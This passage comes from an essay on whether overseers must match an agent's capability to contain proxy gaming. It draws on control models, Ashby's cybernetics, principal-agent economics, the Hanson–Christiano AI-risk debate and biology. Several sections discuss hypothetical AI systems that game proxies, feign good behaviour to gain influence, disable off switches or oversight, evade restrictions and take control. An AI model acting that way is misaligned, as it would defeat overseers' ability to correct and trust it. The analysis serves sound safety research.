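Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model a regulator that observes the state of the world at regular intervals and either keeps the proxy, replaces it or switches the agent off. Without further assumptions, these checks do not help. Before the first check, the agent might destroy a large amount of some feature the proxy omits for a tiny gain in the proxy, so the only policy that is safe in the worst case is to switch the agent off immediately.

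They therefore assume that the agent is efficient, meaning that it lowers omitted features only as far as it needs to in order to raise the proxy. The regulator can then choose what to put in the proxy by *sensitivity*, which is roughly the extra true utility from spending one more unit of resources on a feature:

$$\text{sensitivity of feature } i = \frac{\partial U/\partial s_i}{\partial C/\partial s_i}$$

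In this formula, U is true utility, C is the use of resources and s_i is the level of the feature. If the proxy contains the most sensitive features, an efficient agent moves resources from where they do less good to where they do more. This holds only near the current state, so the regulator must revise the proxy as the world changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that true utility keeps rising as long as the agent never moves too far between checks. In practice, the agent must change the world slowly enough for people to react.

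Neth's example can show how the speed of optimization affects the time a regulator has to step in. If happiness starts at 1 and beauty at 4.17, all the resources are in use and the total is 5.17. Happiness is now the more sensitive feature, so it is the right proxy. True utility rises until both features reach 3.32 and then falls, and the whole gain is gone by the time happiness reaches 4.17 and beauty drops to 1. The regulator has just over three months to step in before then if happiness rises by one unit a month, and about ten days if it rises by ten.

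The loss of true utility grows smoothly the later the regulator stops the agent. Stopping it half a unit past the peak loses about 0.27, and stopping it 0.85 of a unit past the peak loses about 1.47. The loss can never exceed 2.4, because beauty cannot fall below its floor. In this model, the parity argument holds only for reaction time. The regulator must react quickly enough to keep up with the agent, but it doesn't need to plan as well as the agent or know how the agent raises the proxy.

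Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell obtain a stronger result for the case where the agent also leaves every feature outside the current proxy unchanged. At each step, the regulator puts the most and least sensitive features in the proxy and the agent trades one for the other. This process converges to the best possible state.

Neth objects that the regulator must then be able to measure every feature, since the proxy may have to include any of them, and must know how each one affects true utility. A regulator with that much knowledge would hardly need a proxy. Neth considers a more modest strategy, in which the regulator lets the agent optimize until true utility starts to fall, then stops it and looks for a better proxy. This requires the regulator to know only whether true utility is rising or falling. Even that is hard to know if the harm comes late or if other events are also changing the world.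 The agent must also let the regulator stop it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that preserving this interactivity is key to their solution, but their model gives the agent no way to interfere with it.

### When both sides search

In these models, the agent always finds the best way to raise the proxy. Letting both the regulator and the agent search helps show what happens as the agent's search gradually improves. The following calculation uses invented numbers to illustrate this and does not come from any of the papers discussed here.

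Suppose a share h of all possible strategies are exploits, which raise the proxy without serving the goal. The regulator has found and closed a share c of them. The agent tries N strategies at random and uses any open exploit it finds. The chance that it finds at least one is

$$P = 1 - \bigl(1 - h(1-c)\bigr)^N$$

Suppose one strategy in a thousand is an exploit (h = 0.001) and the regulator has closed 90% of the exploits. An agent that tries 100 strategies then has about a 1% chance of finding one that is still open. An agent that tries 10,000, or 6.6 more bits of optimization power, has a 63% chance. To bring this back to 1%, the regulator would have to close 99.9% of the exploits.

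| Strategies tried | 90% of exploits closed | 99% closed | 99.9% closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 9.5% |

Each time the regulator closes nine-tenths of the remaining exploits, the agent can cancel the benefit by searching ten times as much. The chance of failure rises smoothly with the number of tries, with no critical point at which containment breaks. With 90% of exploits closed, it passes 10% at about 1,050 tries and 90% at about 23,000.

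A regulator must also search for exploits to close them. Suppose there are 1,000 exploits, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being found per try, and the regulator samples strategies at random and closes every exploit it finds. It must try about 2.3 million strategies to close 90% of the exploits, far more than the agent, which needs only one exploit. But closing 99.9% takes only 6.9 million tries and leaves about one exploit instead of 100, so the regulator can offset a hundredfold increase in the agent's search by tripling its own.

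This advantage disappears if some exploits are much rarer than others. Suppose exploits that turn up once in a million tries are about as numerous as those that turn up once in a thousand, and the same holds for even rarer ones. The regulator soon closes the common exploits, and the chance of hitting one of the rest then falls only in proportion to its further search. The regulator then has to search about a hundred times as much to offset a hundredfold increase in the agent's search. Whether a regulator must keep pace with its agent therefore depends partly on how many exploits there are at each level of rarity, an empirical question whose answer probably differs between systems.

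The calculation makes strong assumptions. It treats the agent's tries as independent, but a capable agent learns from each attempt and searches where exploits are likely, which would raise its chances well above the figures in the table. It also assumes that nobody detects an exploit after the agent has used it, so it leaves out the deterrent effect of audits and penalties, which would work in the opposite direction. Finally, it treats all exploits as equally harmful.

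### Ashby's law of requisite variety

The British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby published the law of requisite variety in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). The law appears to show directly that a regulator must match what it regulates. *Variety* is the number of distinct states something can take, or the logarithm of that number.

Ashby presents the law of requisite variety as a game between a disturbance and a regulator, played on a table of outcomes. The disturbance picks a row, and the regulator, having seen the row, picks a column. The cell where they meet gives the outcome. The regulator aims to confine the outcomes to as few as possible, ideally one. Ashby adds the condition that no outcome appears twice in the same column, so the same response to two different disturbances always produces different outcomes.

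Suppose there are 16 disturbances and 4 responses. Any given outcome appears at most once in each of the four columns, so it can cover at most 4 of the 16 rows. The regulator is therefore left with at least 16/4 = 4 different outcomes, however cleverly it plays. With variety measured in bits, the disturbances have 4 bits, the responses have 2, and at least 2 bits of variety remain in the outcomes:

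$$V_{\text{outcomes}} \ge V_{\text{disturbances}} - V_{\text{responses}}$$

If the number of disturbances doubles to 32, the regulator needs at least 8 responses to keep the outcomes down to 4. Even with 8, an unfavourable table may leave many more outcomes. Ashby stresses that the law is a fact about how one can arrange entries in a table, so no invention could overturn it.

The limit depends mainly on the condition on the columns. If a single response can deal with many disturbances, the same outcome appears several times in a column and the minimum variety of outcomes falls. With 16 disturbances, 4 responses and each outcome allowed up to four times per column, the regulator may be able to hold the outcome constant. An employer who can dismiss a salesperson for any kind of cheating does not need a separate answer to each trick. Ashby contrasts a tortoise, whose shell absorbs blows of every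 kind, with a fencer, who wears no armour and must parry each thrust. To claim that gaming stays within bounds because regulators answer each new trick is to treat regulators as fencers. A floor under an unmeasured feature, or a proxy that agents cannot fake, works more like the shell, because a single measure can protect against many tricks.

The game also lets the regulator see the disturbance before responding. Ashby points out that a regulator can counter no more variety than it can take in and pass on, a limit he calls its capacity as a channel of communication. This limit may constrain the overseer of a capable AI system more than a shortage of responses does, because the overseer cannot respond to gaming it does not see. But the channel only has to carry the information that matters for the task. In one of Ashby's exercises, an insect faces ten dangers, each of which may or may not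 be present in a given second. Tracking them takes 10 bits a second, well within the 2,000 that its optic nerve can carry.

Two recent papers apply the law of requisite variety to AI. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) uses it to argue that a single audit cannot be the only check on a fleet of AI agents, because the audit happens once while the agents keep producing new behaviour. The paper presents this as a qualitative application, not a proof. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) distinguishes the responses a controller could make from those it will make, and argues that only those it will make count towards requisite variety. A controller may also have the right response but be too slow to use it. The same distinction seems to apply to the agent, so that one able to game a proxy in a thousand ways but willing to use only two presents its regulator with two disturbances.

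### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970) prove a narrower result than their title, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, suggests. If regulation did require a model of the thing regulated, a regulator might have to be able to represent everything its agent could do.

Conant and Ashby define the best regulator as the one that makes outcomes most predictable, as measured by entropy. Such a regulator may respond to the same event in different ways, but all those responses must lead to the same outcome. If two of them led to different outcomes, the regulator could make outcomes more predictable by using one more often and the other less. The simplest such regulator therefore uses only one response for each event. Conant and Ashby call it a model of the system because its actions are a function of the system's events.

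This is a very weak sense of "model". The function may assign the same response to every event, if that response always leads to the same outcome. The regulator also doesn't have to be good in the ordinary sense. One that always kept a hospital ward at freezing point would count as optimal, because the temperature would be perfectly predictable. Conant and Ashby also admit that other regulators can do equally well without being models, but dismiss these as "unnecessarily complex". In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth (2021) suggests that the title and summary of Conant and Ashby's paper may be the most misleading he has seen on any mathematical paper, since people usually think that making a model means reconstructing a system's variables.

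Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a replacement for the good regulator theorem that, unlike the original, covers every regulator. They count something as a regulator if, from suitable starting conditions, it keeps itself and its surroundings within a set of acceptable states indefinitely, as a thermostat may keep a room between 19 and 25 degrees. An observer can always interpret a regulator's internal states as beliefs about its environment that it updates consistently as information comes in. But the observer supplies this interpretation, and the beliefs may be trivial. The theorem has to allow for this because researchers have built many simple devices that perform tasks with no apparent internal model.

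A regulator needs enough suitable responses to the disturbances that affect its goal, and enough information to choose between them. Neither requisite variety nor the good regulator theorem implies that it must also match its agent in general capability. For example, a thermostat can control a furnace it could not design. Requisite variety supports a limited version of the parity argument. If every new form of gaming needs its own response, a regulator whose responses do not increase with the agent's forms of gaming must eventually lose control of some outcomes. The law cannot be used to determine which real systems meet this condition. It also assumes a fixed table of outcomes, but a capable agent might change the table by disabling responses the regulator was relying on.

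### Whether a solvable model could settle the extreme case

Models in which the agent cannot tamper with the floors, the off switch or the table leave out much of what people fear from very advanced AI. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) ask what a model would have to include to test those fears. They consider the hypothesis that almost any goal would lead to human extinction if an AI pursued it to the extreme, but take no position on whether the hypothesis is true.

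They examine the following argument for the hypothesis. People will specify their values imperfectly. An agent with an imperfect goal has reason to dismantle or rearrange almost anything for resources, and humans will not survive if it goes far enough. Restrictions will not stop a sufficiently powerful agent, because it can work through other people, build other agents, break the restrictions or do something nobody foresaw.

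Kovarik and colleagues compare the task to checking whether a rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon moves. A model with a stationary Moon is no use, however precise it is. In the same way, a model that is to test the argument about AI must contain the things on which the argument depends:

- What people care about, such as being alive or happy, must consist of smaller parts and not be a basic quantity in the model.
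- The agent must be able to modify or dismantle nearly everything.
- Human extinction must be a possible outcome.
- There must be at least one way round restrictions, such as other agents who respond flexibly, the ability to make copies of itself, restrictions that are themselves part of the environment, or effects unknown to the designer.

The model must also be a serious attempt to represent reality. A rigorous proof would also require experts to find a strategy for each goal and show that it is nearly optimal. They can do this for toy problems and some forms of poker. But each condition on the list makes a model more complicated, and the real world, which meets all of them, is far too complicated to solve.

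By these standards, none of the models above can settle the extreme case. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's platform example, community well-being is a number, and the agent cannot interfere with the regulator's checks. These simplifications make their theorems possible, but a floor that contains an unlimited optimizer in the model may not contain one in reality. The pessimistic results may not carry over either, since an agent that reliably ruins a simplified world might meet obstacles in the real one.

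Kovarik and colleagues infer from the complexity each condition adds that no model can be both solvable and informative. They don't prove this, and a better abstraction might show that they are wrong. Experiments can't easily replace such a model, because a direct test could require building the dangerous system. They think researchers could divide the problem into parts and study each in a manageable model. Reaction time and the distribution of exploits are plausible candidates. In their view, the hypothesis can still apply when the proxy is regularly replaced, because an agent that receives continual human feedback can treat long-term human approval as its target. The hypothesis concerns only the limit of extreme optimization, so even a proof of it would not show how much optimization it would take to cause a disaster.

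## Economic theory of principals who know less than their agents

Economists usually assume that an agent knows more than its regulator, whom they call the *principal*. In the standard principal-agent model, the principal offers a contract, the agent chooses how hard to work, and luck also affects the result. The principal sees the result but not the effort, and pays what the contract specifies. Principals often do fairly well in such models despite knowing less, which seems to count against the idea that a regulator has to match its agents.

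Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, sets out a simple version. The agent receives a salary plus a bonus, which is a rate b times output. A rate of 1 would give the agent the full value of any extra output, and so a strong reason to work. It would also expose the agent to all the luck, and an agent who dislikes risk would want compensation for that. The best rate is a compromise:

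$$b^* = \frac{1}{1 + r\sigma^2 c''}$$

Here r is the agent's dislike of risk, σ² is the variance of the luck, and c'' is how quickly the cost of each additional unit of effort rises. The best incentive is weaker when the measure is noisier.

An agent cannot game this contract, because output stands for everything the principal wants. Gibbons admits with some embarrassment that the model cannot even represent the problem described in the title of Steven Kerr's 1975 article "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B".

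### Weaker incentives for worse measures

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) models an agent who divides effort between several tasks. In one example, a homeowner wants a building contractor to finish on time and to take care over details. The homeowner can measure how late the job is but not how carefully it is done, and a careless job is worth nothing. Any bonus for finishing on time would lead the contractor to put all its effort into speed, so the best contract contains no bonus, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. The same reasoning supports critics who would rather pay teachers a fixed wage than reward them for test scores.

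A fixed wage works in this model because the contractor will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and has no preference about how to divide it. This willingness to work may also matter when agents compete. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* (Braganza, 2022) combines a multitask model with a simulation in which practices spread among competitors if they raise the proxy. Selection alone would lead competitors to serve only the proxy, but their own interest in the goal can limit this.

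A principal can also redesign the job instead of changing the pay. Holmström and Milgrom find that restricting an agent's other activities can substitute for rewarding the one that matters. They also find that it helps to give easily measured tasks to one worker and hard-to-measure tasks to another.

The economist George Baker, in work published in 1992 and 2002, studied proxies that reward the wrong actions. In Gibbons's version, the agent chooses two actions, a₁ and a₂, and the cost of each is half its square. The agent's true contribution is f₁a₁ + f₂a₂, but the principal pays a bonus on the proxy g₁a₁ + g₂a₂. The best bonus rate is

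$$b^* = \frac{f_1g_1 + f_2g_2}{g_1^2 + g_2^2} = \frac{|f|}{|g|}\cos\theta$$

where θ is the angle between the two sets of weights, f and g. If the weights point the same way, rewarding the proxy also rewards the goal. If they are at right angles, a bonus achieves nothing useful and the best rate is zero.

Suppose the first action is real work and the second is gaming, which is worth nothing to the principal. A unit of real work adds 1 to the proxy and a unit of gaming adds k, so k measures the agent's skill at gaming. The best bonus rate is then 1/(1 + k²). The table applies Gibbons's formulas to this invented case. Surplus is the value of the real work minus the cost of all the agent's effort.

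| Skill at gaming (k) | Best bonus rate | Surplus at the best rate | Surplus if the rate stays at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −1.5 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −4 |

If the principal knows k and adjusts the rate, the surplus shrinks smoothly as k rises and never falls below zero, but if the rate stays at 1, the loss grows without limit. At that rate, with k at 3, the principal pays for ten units of measured performance and gets one unit of real work. To avoid this, the principal has to know how good the agent is at gaming, but doesn't need to match that skill or know the tricks. However, lowering the rate to 0.1 also cuts the real work to a tenth.

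A strong correlation between a proxy and the goal is weak evidence that the proxy is safe to reward. Baker also disputed the common belief that such a correlation makes a proxy good, and Gibbons explains why with an example. A company's earnings and its stock price may move together because the business cycle affects both, but a bonus based on earnings would still lead managers to neglect the long term.

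In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2018) uses the bank Wells Fargo as an example of manipulation. The bank rewarded branch managers for selling more products to existing customers, which was very profitable for years. As the bank tightened the sales goals, some managers opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. These accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million, but it paid $185 million in penalties, and Holmström considers the damage to its reputation a far larger cost.

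Some gaming comes from the shape of the contract, and a flat rate is enough to stop it, as with Moldoveanu's salesperson. Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels (2018), in *Optimal Contracts with a Risk-Taking Agent*, get a similar result for agents who can gamble with their output at no cost. If the agent is indifferent to risk and the principal cannot make the agent pay for losses, the principal's most profitable contract gives the agent a constant share of output.

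Gabriel Carroll showed in a 2015 paper, which Holmström praises, that a constant share can even protect a principal who doesn't know everything the agent can do. Suppose the agent keeps half the output, and the principal knows of one method that yields 100 and costs the agent 20. The agent nets 30 from that method, so it will switch to an unknown one only if it nets at least 30 there too. The agent's half of the output must then be at least 30, and so must the principal's, however clever the agent is. But this guarantee covers only the output that the two sides share. If that output is a count of bank accounts, the principal is guaranteed only a number of accounts.

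### Rents from private information

An agent's *rent* is whatever it earns beyond the least it would have accepted for the job. Suppose a government wants a bridge worth $150 million to the public, and the only available builder knows whether its cost will be $60 million or $100 million. The government thinks these equally likely. If it offers $100 million, it is sure to get the bridge and gains $50 million. If it offers $60 million, a high-cost builder will refuse, so the expected gain is only $45 million. The higher offer is better, and it gives a low-cost builder a rent of $40 million.

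A regulator can reduce this rent by offering a choice of contracts. According to the Nobel Prize's *Popular information* on Jean Tirole, he and Jean-Jacques Laffont showed in 1986 how a regulator can use this choice to make up for not knowing a monopoly's costs. A low-cost builder will tend to choose a fixed price, because it keeps whatever it saves. A high-cost builder will prefer a contract that reimburses more of its spending. The government thus learns something about the builder's costs from its choice, without needing expertise in bridge building.

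The builder profits from its private information, but the government still gains from hiring it. In this example, the rent cannot exceed $40 million, the difference between the two possible costs, and the government can always decide not to build.

### When penalties deter gaming

A principal can also punish gaming. By the logic of the economist Gary Becker's 1968 analysis of crime, gaming is unprofitable if

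$$p \times F > G$$

where p is the chance of detection, F is the penalty and G is the gain. Suppose a contractor can save $10,000 by falsifying a safety test, keeps the money even if caught, and cares only about average profit. The principal detects one such fraud in five and imposes a penalty of $60,000. The expected penalty is $12,000, so the fraud doesn't pay. A more capable contractor could change any of the three terms.

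| Contractor | Chance of detection | Penalty | Expected penalty | Gain | Does fraud pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20% | $60,000 | $12,000 | $10,000 | No |
| Hides fraud better | 10% | $60,000 | $6,000 | $10,000 | Yes |
| Finds a more lucrative fraud | 20% | $60,000 | $12,000 | $30,000 | Yes |
| Can escape half the penalty | 20% | $30,000 | $6,000 | $10,000 | Yes |
| A tenth better at all three | 18% | $54,000 | $9,720 | $11,000 | Yes |

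For one contractor with one opportunity, deterrence either works or fails, and a small improvement in all three terms can change the outcome. Among many contractors whose opportunities differ in value, deterrence would fail gradually, as fraud became worthwhile for one contractor after another.

The principal can raise the penalty only up to what the agent has to lose. If the agent has $50,000 to lose, deterring a gain of $10,000 requires a detection rate above 20%, and deterring a gain of $40,000 requires one above 80%. The penalty cannot deter gains above $50,000 even if the principal catches every fraud. Confiscating the gain as well would help, since a detection rate just above 50% would then deter a gain of $50,000, but a court cannot confiscate a gain that consists of power over the court.

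In the 1970s, the economist James Mirrlees showed that a principal that can punish without limit can come as close as it likes to the outcome it would get if it could see the agent's effort. In his model, a result far below normal is overwhelming evidence that the agent didn't work hard. The principal punishes only such results, so a hard-working agent runs almost no risk, but the punishment is harsh enough that the threat still works. Making punishment rarer and harsher brings the principal closer to the outcome it wants. Holmström calls the example extremely unrealistic. It requires that the agent's suffering have no limit, and it works badly once the agent can learn how things are going before deciding how hard to work.

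### The dispute over AI

In 2019, Hanson and Christiano disagreed about what this research implies for AI. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) argues that machine learning will make measurable goals, such as reducing reported crime, much easier to pursue than hard-to-measure ones, such as preventing crime. He predicts that people will at first notice bad proxies and correct them. Eventually, correcting them will become too complex for human reasoning, and people will hand the task to automated systems that pursue measurable goals of their own. People will get richer for a while but gradually lose control of where society is heading.

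Christiano also fears that training will produce AI systems that seek influence and behave well only because doing so gains them influence. He argues that whoever suppresses these systems needs an "epistemic advantage", meaning they must understand more than the systems do. This requirement is stricter than the parity argument's, because matching the systems' understanding would not be enough.

Hanson (2019), in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, replied that the large literature on agency problems does not support this fear. He finds it plausible that losses grow roughly in proportion to what agents produce, so principals whose agents do twice as much lose about twice as much but still come out ahead. The literature has not found that smarter agents cause more trouble, other things being equal. Its models typically assume perfectly rational agents, yet the losses in them are modest. Hanson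 imagines a twelve-year-old who hires people to manage a fortune or a kingdom. He doubts that the child would be worse off with more capable managers, and says that anyone who thinks AI is radically different has to argue for it.

However, Hanson lists conditions that make agency harder, including hidden information, hidden actions and agents who can easily coordinate. A more capable agent could make all of these worse. Also, models that assume perfectly rational agents cannot show what happens as agents become more rational.

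In *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...*, Armstrong (2019) answered Hanson with examples of real child monarchs. Richard III, protector of the young Edward V of England, deposed the boy and probably had him killed. Athitayawong became king of Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, at ten, and his chief administrator deposed him after 36 days. Armstrong concludes that Hanson's argument depends on institutions that punish serious abuse. One commenter objected that Armstrong had picked only the failures. To show that a gap in ability makes betrayal more likely, one would have to compare how often advisers depose child monarchs with how often they depose adult ones.

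Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, asked whether the economic models cover the AI agents in dispute. Christiano told them that his scenario doesn't require unusually large rents. He said ordinary rents could make AI systems rich as a group, and the danger is what they might do with their wealth. He compared this to the rise of China, which makes Americans richer in absolute terms unless it leads to conflict. Christiano's worry would therefore remain even if Hanson is right that losses grow only in proportion. Carlier and Davidson point out that if an agent spends its pay on a gun and shoots the principal, the principal's loss does not count as a rent.

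They also considered accidents, in which an AI system takes a harmful action that nobody thought of. Most economic models rule out such accidents by assuming that the principal knows every action open to the agent. The economist Daniel Garrett told them that it is easy to write a model in which a principal rewards lower carbon emissions without knowing of a chemical reaction that would lower emissions but also kill everyone. He suggested that economists pay little attention to such models because the conclusion is so immediate.

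After an extensive search and conversations with several contract theorists, Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the principal's reasoning was more limited than the agent's. Economists more often study the reverse, such as a firm that exploits its customers' mistakes. In 2020, hardly anyone had modelled a large gap in which the agent was more capable, so the absence of disasters from the literature was weak evidence that such a gap is safe.

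Hanson objected in the comments that any theory's models can be called limited or sensitive to their assumptions. He added that if ignorance of what agents can do caused many real agency failures, economists would have good reason to model it, and that simple models can be useful, as supply and demand shows. In reply, one of the two conceded that AI accidents would involve far more ignorance than ordinary cases, and that this departure from past experience counts against the scenario, but argued that a sudden and massive gap in intelligence would fairly naturally produce such a departure.

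There is some historical evidence for Hanson's view. The researcher Ben Garfinkel, whom Carlier and Davidson cite, observed that since the industrial revolution people have used more proxies and optimized them harder, while life has kept improving. But those who pursued the proxies were mostly people and companies subject to the law. In *Conversation with Robin Hanson on AI risk and forecasting*, from September 2019, Hanson also expects clear signs of trouble before it is too late. Christiano is less confident, because if people fix small failures promptly, they may never see a medium-sized one to warn them.

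### Courts and the option to refuse

Principal-agent theory gives good reason to doubt that a principal must be about as capable as its agent. In its models, agents routinely know more than their principals, who still gain from hiring them. But the principals have help from institutions. Holmström and Milgrom, for instance, assume that courts enforce contracts perfectly. A builder may know far more about construction than its client, but the courts and the police are far more powerful than the builder. So the institutions behind the principal may be at least roughly as powerful as the agent, even when the principal alone is much weaker.

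Gibbons describes *relational contracts*, which both sides honour without a court because future business is worth more to them than cheating once. Carlier and Davidson doubt that these contracts would restrain AI systems too powerful for the police and the army to control, since such systems would have little to gain from working with humans. They expect people to promptly stop using AI systems if contracts with them become unenforceable. A commenter replied that people might keep using the systems because the benefits outweigh the losses they can see, or because the systems deceive them.

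Enforcement also depends on detection. *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (Clarke, 2020) argues that people who tamper with a measure tend to get caught because outsiders can usually understand how human institutions work, and that AI systems may be harder to catch. The AI researcher Rohin Shah replied that people can inspect a machine-learning system more easily than a human brain, so replacing individual workers with AI should make little difference. Another commenter pointed out that one can ask a newspaper editor why a story is on the front page, but it is harder to learn why an algorithm showed someone a particular post. Shah expected AI systems to communicate in ordinary language, as many now do, but their explanations help with detection only if they are true.

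The principal's other safeguard is the option to refuse, which in the bridge example limits the government's loss to the value of a bridge it does not build. Clarke argues that this option could disappear if companies that refuse to use AI lose to competitors that accept it, or if a society comes to depend on AI so heavily that it cannot function without it. Clarke compares this to the British colonization of New Zealand. Trade with the British made Māori better off at first, and no chief could easily refuse it because rival chiefs were getting guns. The British later turned to manipulation, confiscation and war, and Māori as a whole lost much of their control over their own future.

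## Evidence from biology

Biology shows how well proxies work without the courts and other institutions that protect an employer, as in the relationship between an embryo and its mother or between a gene and the rest of its genome. Some biological agents evolve no faster than their regulators, while others evolve many thousands of times faster, so these cases can help test whether containing proxy gaming requires the regulator and agent to have roughly equal capabilities.

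### Capability without planning

Natural selection has no foresight, so capability here means how fast a population comes across useful mutations. That depends on population size, the mutation rate, the number of places in the genome where a change would help, and the length of a generation:

$$\text{useful mutations per year} = \frac{\text{gene copies} \times \text{mutation rate} \times \text{useful sites}}{\text{generation time in years}}$$

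In a hypothetical mammal species with 100,000 breeding adults, two copies of each gene per animal and a generation of ten years, a site that mutates once in 100 million copies produces a particular mutation about once in 5,000 years. A virus that makes a billion copies of itself a day inside one animal, with an error at a given site once in 100,000 copies, produces a particular mutation 10,000 times a day. The mammal species makes up some of the difference if mutations at many sites would help. With 1,000 such sites, it gets a useful mutation about every five years.

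The formula measures only the supply of mutations. Most new mutations, even useful ones, die out by chance, and a population may already carry the variant it needs. Biological cases therefore provide evidence about the speed and breadth of search, but little about agents that plan.

| Case | Regulator | Agents | Goal | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early pregnancy | Mother's body | Embryos | Healthy offspring | Hormone level |
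| Inheritance | Rest of the genome | Selfish genes | Survival and reproduction of the organism | Copies passed on |
| Viral infection | Immune system | Viruses in infected cells | Killing infected cells and sparing healthy ones | "Self" markers on the cell surface |
| Cancer | Body | Its own cells | Working organs | Signals that permit growth or prevent attack |

Some of these examples are closer to proxy gaming than others. John and colleagues distinguish the proxy treadmill from other evolutionary arms races, such as those between predators and prey, because the treadmill always involves a signal and its interpretation. A gazelle that outruns a cheetah, for example, has not exploited a signal. By this test, the hormone and the self markers are true proxies, but selfish genes and much of cancer are better treated as analogies because often nothing interprets a signal.

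### Embryos and their mothers

Pregnancy demands a lot from a mother, so in evolutionary terms she does better to end an unpromising one early and conceive again. Her body cannot measure an embryo's prospects directly. In *Embryo Selection and Mate Choice*, which introduced the proxy treadmill, McCoy and Haig argue that her body relies on a hormone instead.

After ovulation, the follicle that released the egg becomes the corpus luteum, a small gland that makes progesterone, which maintains the lining of the womb. The mother's pituitary gland keeps the corpus luteum working by releasing luteinizing hormone (LH), but the amount of LH the corpus luteum needs rises quickly. If it doesn't get enough, progesterone falls, and about two weeks after ovulation the lining comes away with any embryo in it. By the seventh week the placenta can make enough progesterone on its own, so the test applies only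 in the first weeks.

Human embryos pass this test by making chorionic gonadotropin (CG), a close copy of LH and the hormone that pregnancy tests detect. McCoy and Haig conjecture that CG began as a way around the mother's screening, because an embryo that made it could maintain the corpus luteum whatever its own quality. Mothers then evolved to require more CG, which made the signal informative again, because an embryo can make large amounts only if its machinery for building proteins and attaching sugars to them works.

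Embryos have since evolved two ways of raising the level of CG without being any healthier. One is extra copies of the gene for the part of the hormone that distinguishes it from LH. Humans have six copies per set of chromosomes, and rhesus macaques have three. The other is a hormone that lasts longer in the blood, partly because the molecule has an extra tail. At a steady rate of production, the level of a hormone is proportional to its half-life. McCoy and Haig give LH a half-life of 21 to 25 minutes and human CG one of 11 to 462 hours. *LHCGR phamacodynamic effects during follicular maturation*, a more recent comparison, puts LH at about 90 minutes. Even with that figure and the shortest half-life for CG, the same rate of production would maintain a level of CG about seven times that of LH.

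Horses evolved their own chorionic gonadotropin (CG) independently, and it has a tail similar to that of human CG and also outlasts luteinizing hormone (LH). Because these features evolved in two separate lineages, the human case is less likely to be an accident.

Raising the required level can undo this kind of gaming. Suppose a new gene copy doubles an embryo's hormone output. While the copy is rare, a weak embryo that has it can outscore a healthy one that lacks it. Once all embryos have it, every output has doubled, and a mother whose threshold has also doubled rejects the same embryos as before. The proxy therefore misleads mainly while the gene copy is spreading. Afterwards, the system is still wasteful, because embryos produce and mothers require enormous amounts of hormone.

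Neither side searches faster in this case. Every mother was once an embryo, so the genes for making CG and for responding to it belong to one population, with the same generation time and about the same mutation rate. McCoy and Haig nearly make the parity argument when they write that honest assessment is possible "as long as the examiner stays one step ahead of the examinee". But mother and embryo also share half their genes, and a daughter may later have to screen her own embryos. This common interest could limit gaming as much as equal speed does.

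It is also unclear how well the mother's screening works. McCoy and Haig report that at least 22% of human embryos, and perhaps more than 70%, die in the first month after conception. Keegan and Patten (2022) note in *Selfish evolution of placental hormones* that many lost embryos have abnormal chromosomes, as expected if mothers reject weak embryos. However, a large share of all embryos have some chromosomal instability.

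Keegan and Patten propose a different explanation, in which the losses may not serve the mother at all. The genes for the distinctive parts of LH and CG lie next to each other, so they are usually inherited together. Imagine a version of this pair that makes mothers produce less LH and embryos produce more CG. A mother with one copy of it would tend to lose the embryos that didn't inherit it, because only those with the extra CG could make up for her low LH. The pair would spread by eliminating its rivals. Keegan and Patten call this *gestational drive*, and show that it can begin when

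$$t > 2s$$

where t is the share of non-inheriting embryos that die as a result, and s is the share of her lifetime offspring that the mother loses. If she replaces most lost pregnancies, s stays small. With s at 10%, the pair spreads if it kills more than 20% of the embryos that lack it.

Both explanations predict that embryos take over production of the hormone, and both could be true. They differ on whether early losses exceed the number best for mothers, which nobody has measured. They also differ on which genes should change. Gestational drive requires neighbouring genes, so it cannot explain changes in the mother's LH receptor, whose gene is on another chromosome.

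The wider evidence for escalation is weak so far. *Cell type and cell signalling innovations underlying mammalian pregnancy* tested whether mammal species with stronger fetal signals have weaker maternal responses. It found no overall trend, but it covered too few species to rule one out. Mothers may also have controls that don't depend on hormones. According to *Placental crises*, a review of how placentas evolved, maternal tissue determines how many layers of cells separate the mother's blood from the placenta.

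Mate choice shows that equal speed does not guarantee containment. Choosers and displayers belong to the same species, so they too have the same generation time, but McCoy and Haig describe very different outcomes:

- Small male dwarf mongooses place their scent marks higher than expected, and most males do handstands to mark. If handstands began as a trick, the height of a mark would have become a fair guide to size again once every male did them.
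- Male nursery web spiders court females with food wrapped in silk. In 58% of field trials the parcel was worthless.
- Male long-tailed dance flies prefer females with swollen abdomens, which in a related species indicate developed eggs. The females swallow air to inflate pouches on the abdomen, which hides the state of their eggs completely.

The dance flies still exist, which also shows that a species can survive with a proxy that has failed.

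### Selfish genes and the parliament of genes

An animal has two copies of most genes and passes on one of each pair at random, with equal odds. A gene can therefore usually leave more copies only by helping the animal reproduce. Selfish genetic elements are an exception. Ågren and Clark (2018) define them in *Selfish genetic elements* as stretches of DNA that can increase their own transmission at the expense of other genes, even if the organism gains nothing or is harmed.

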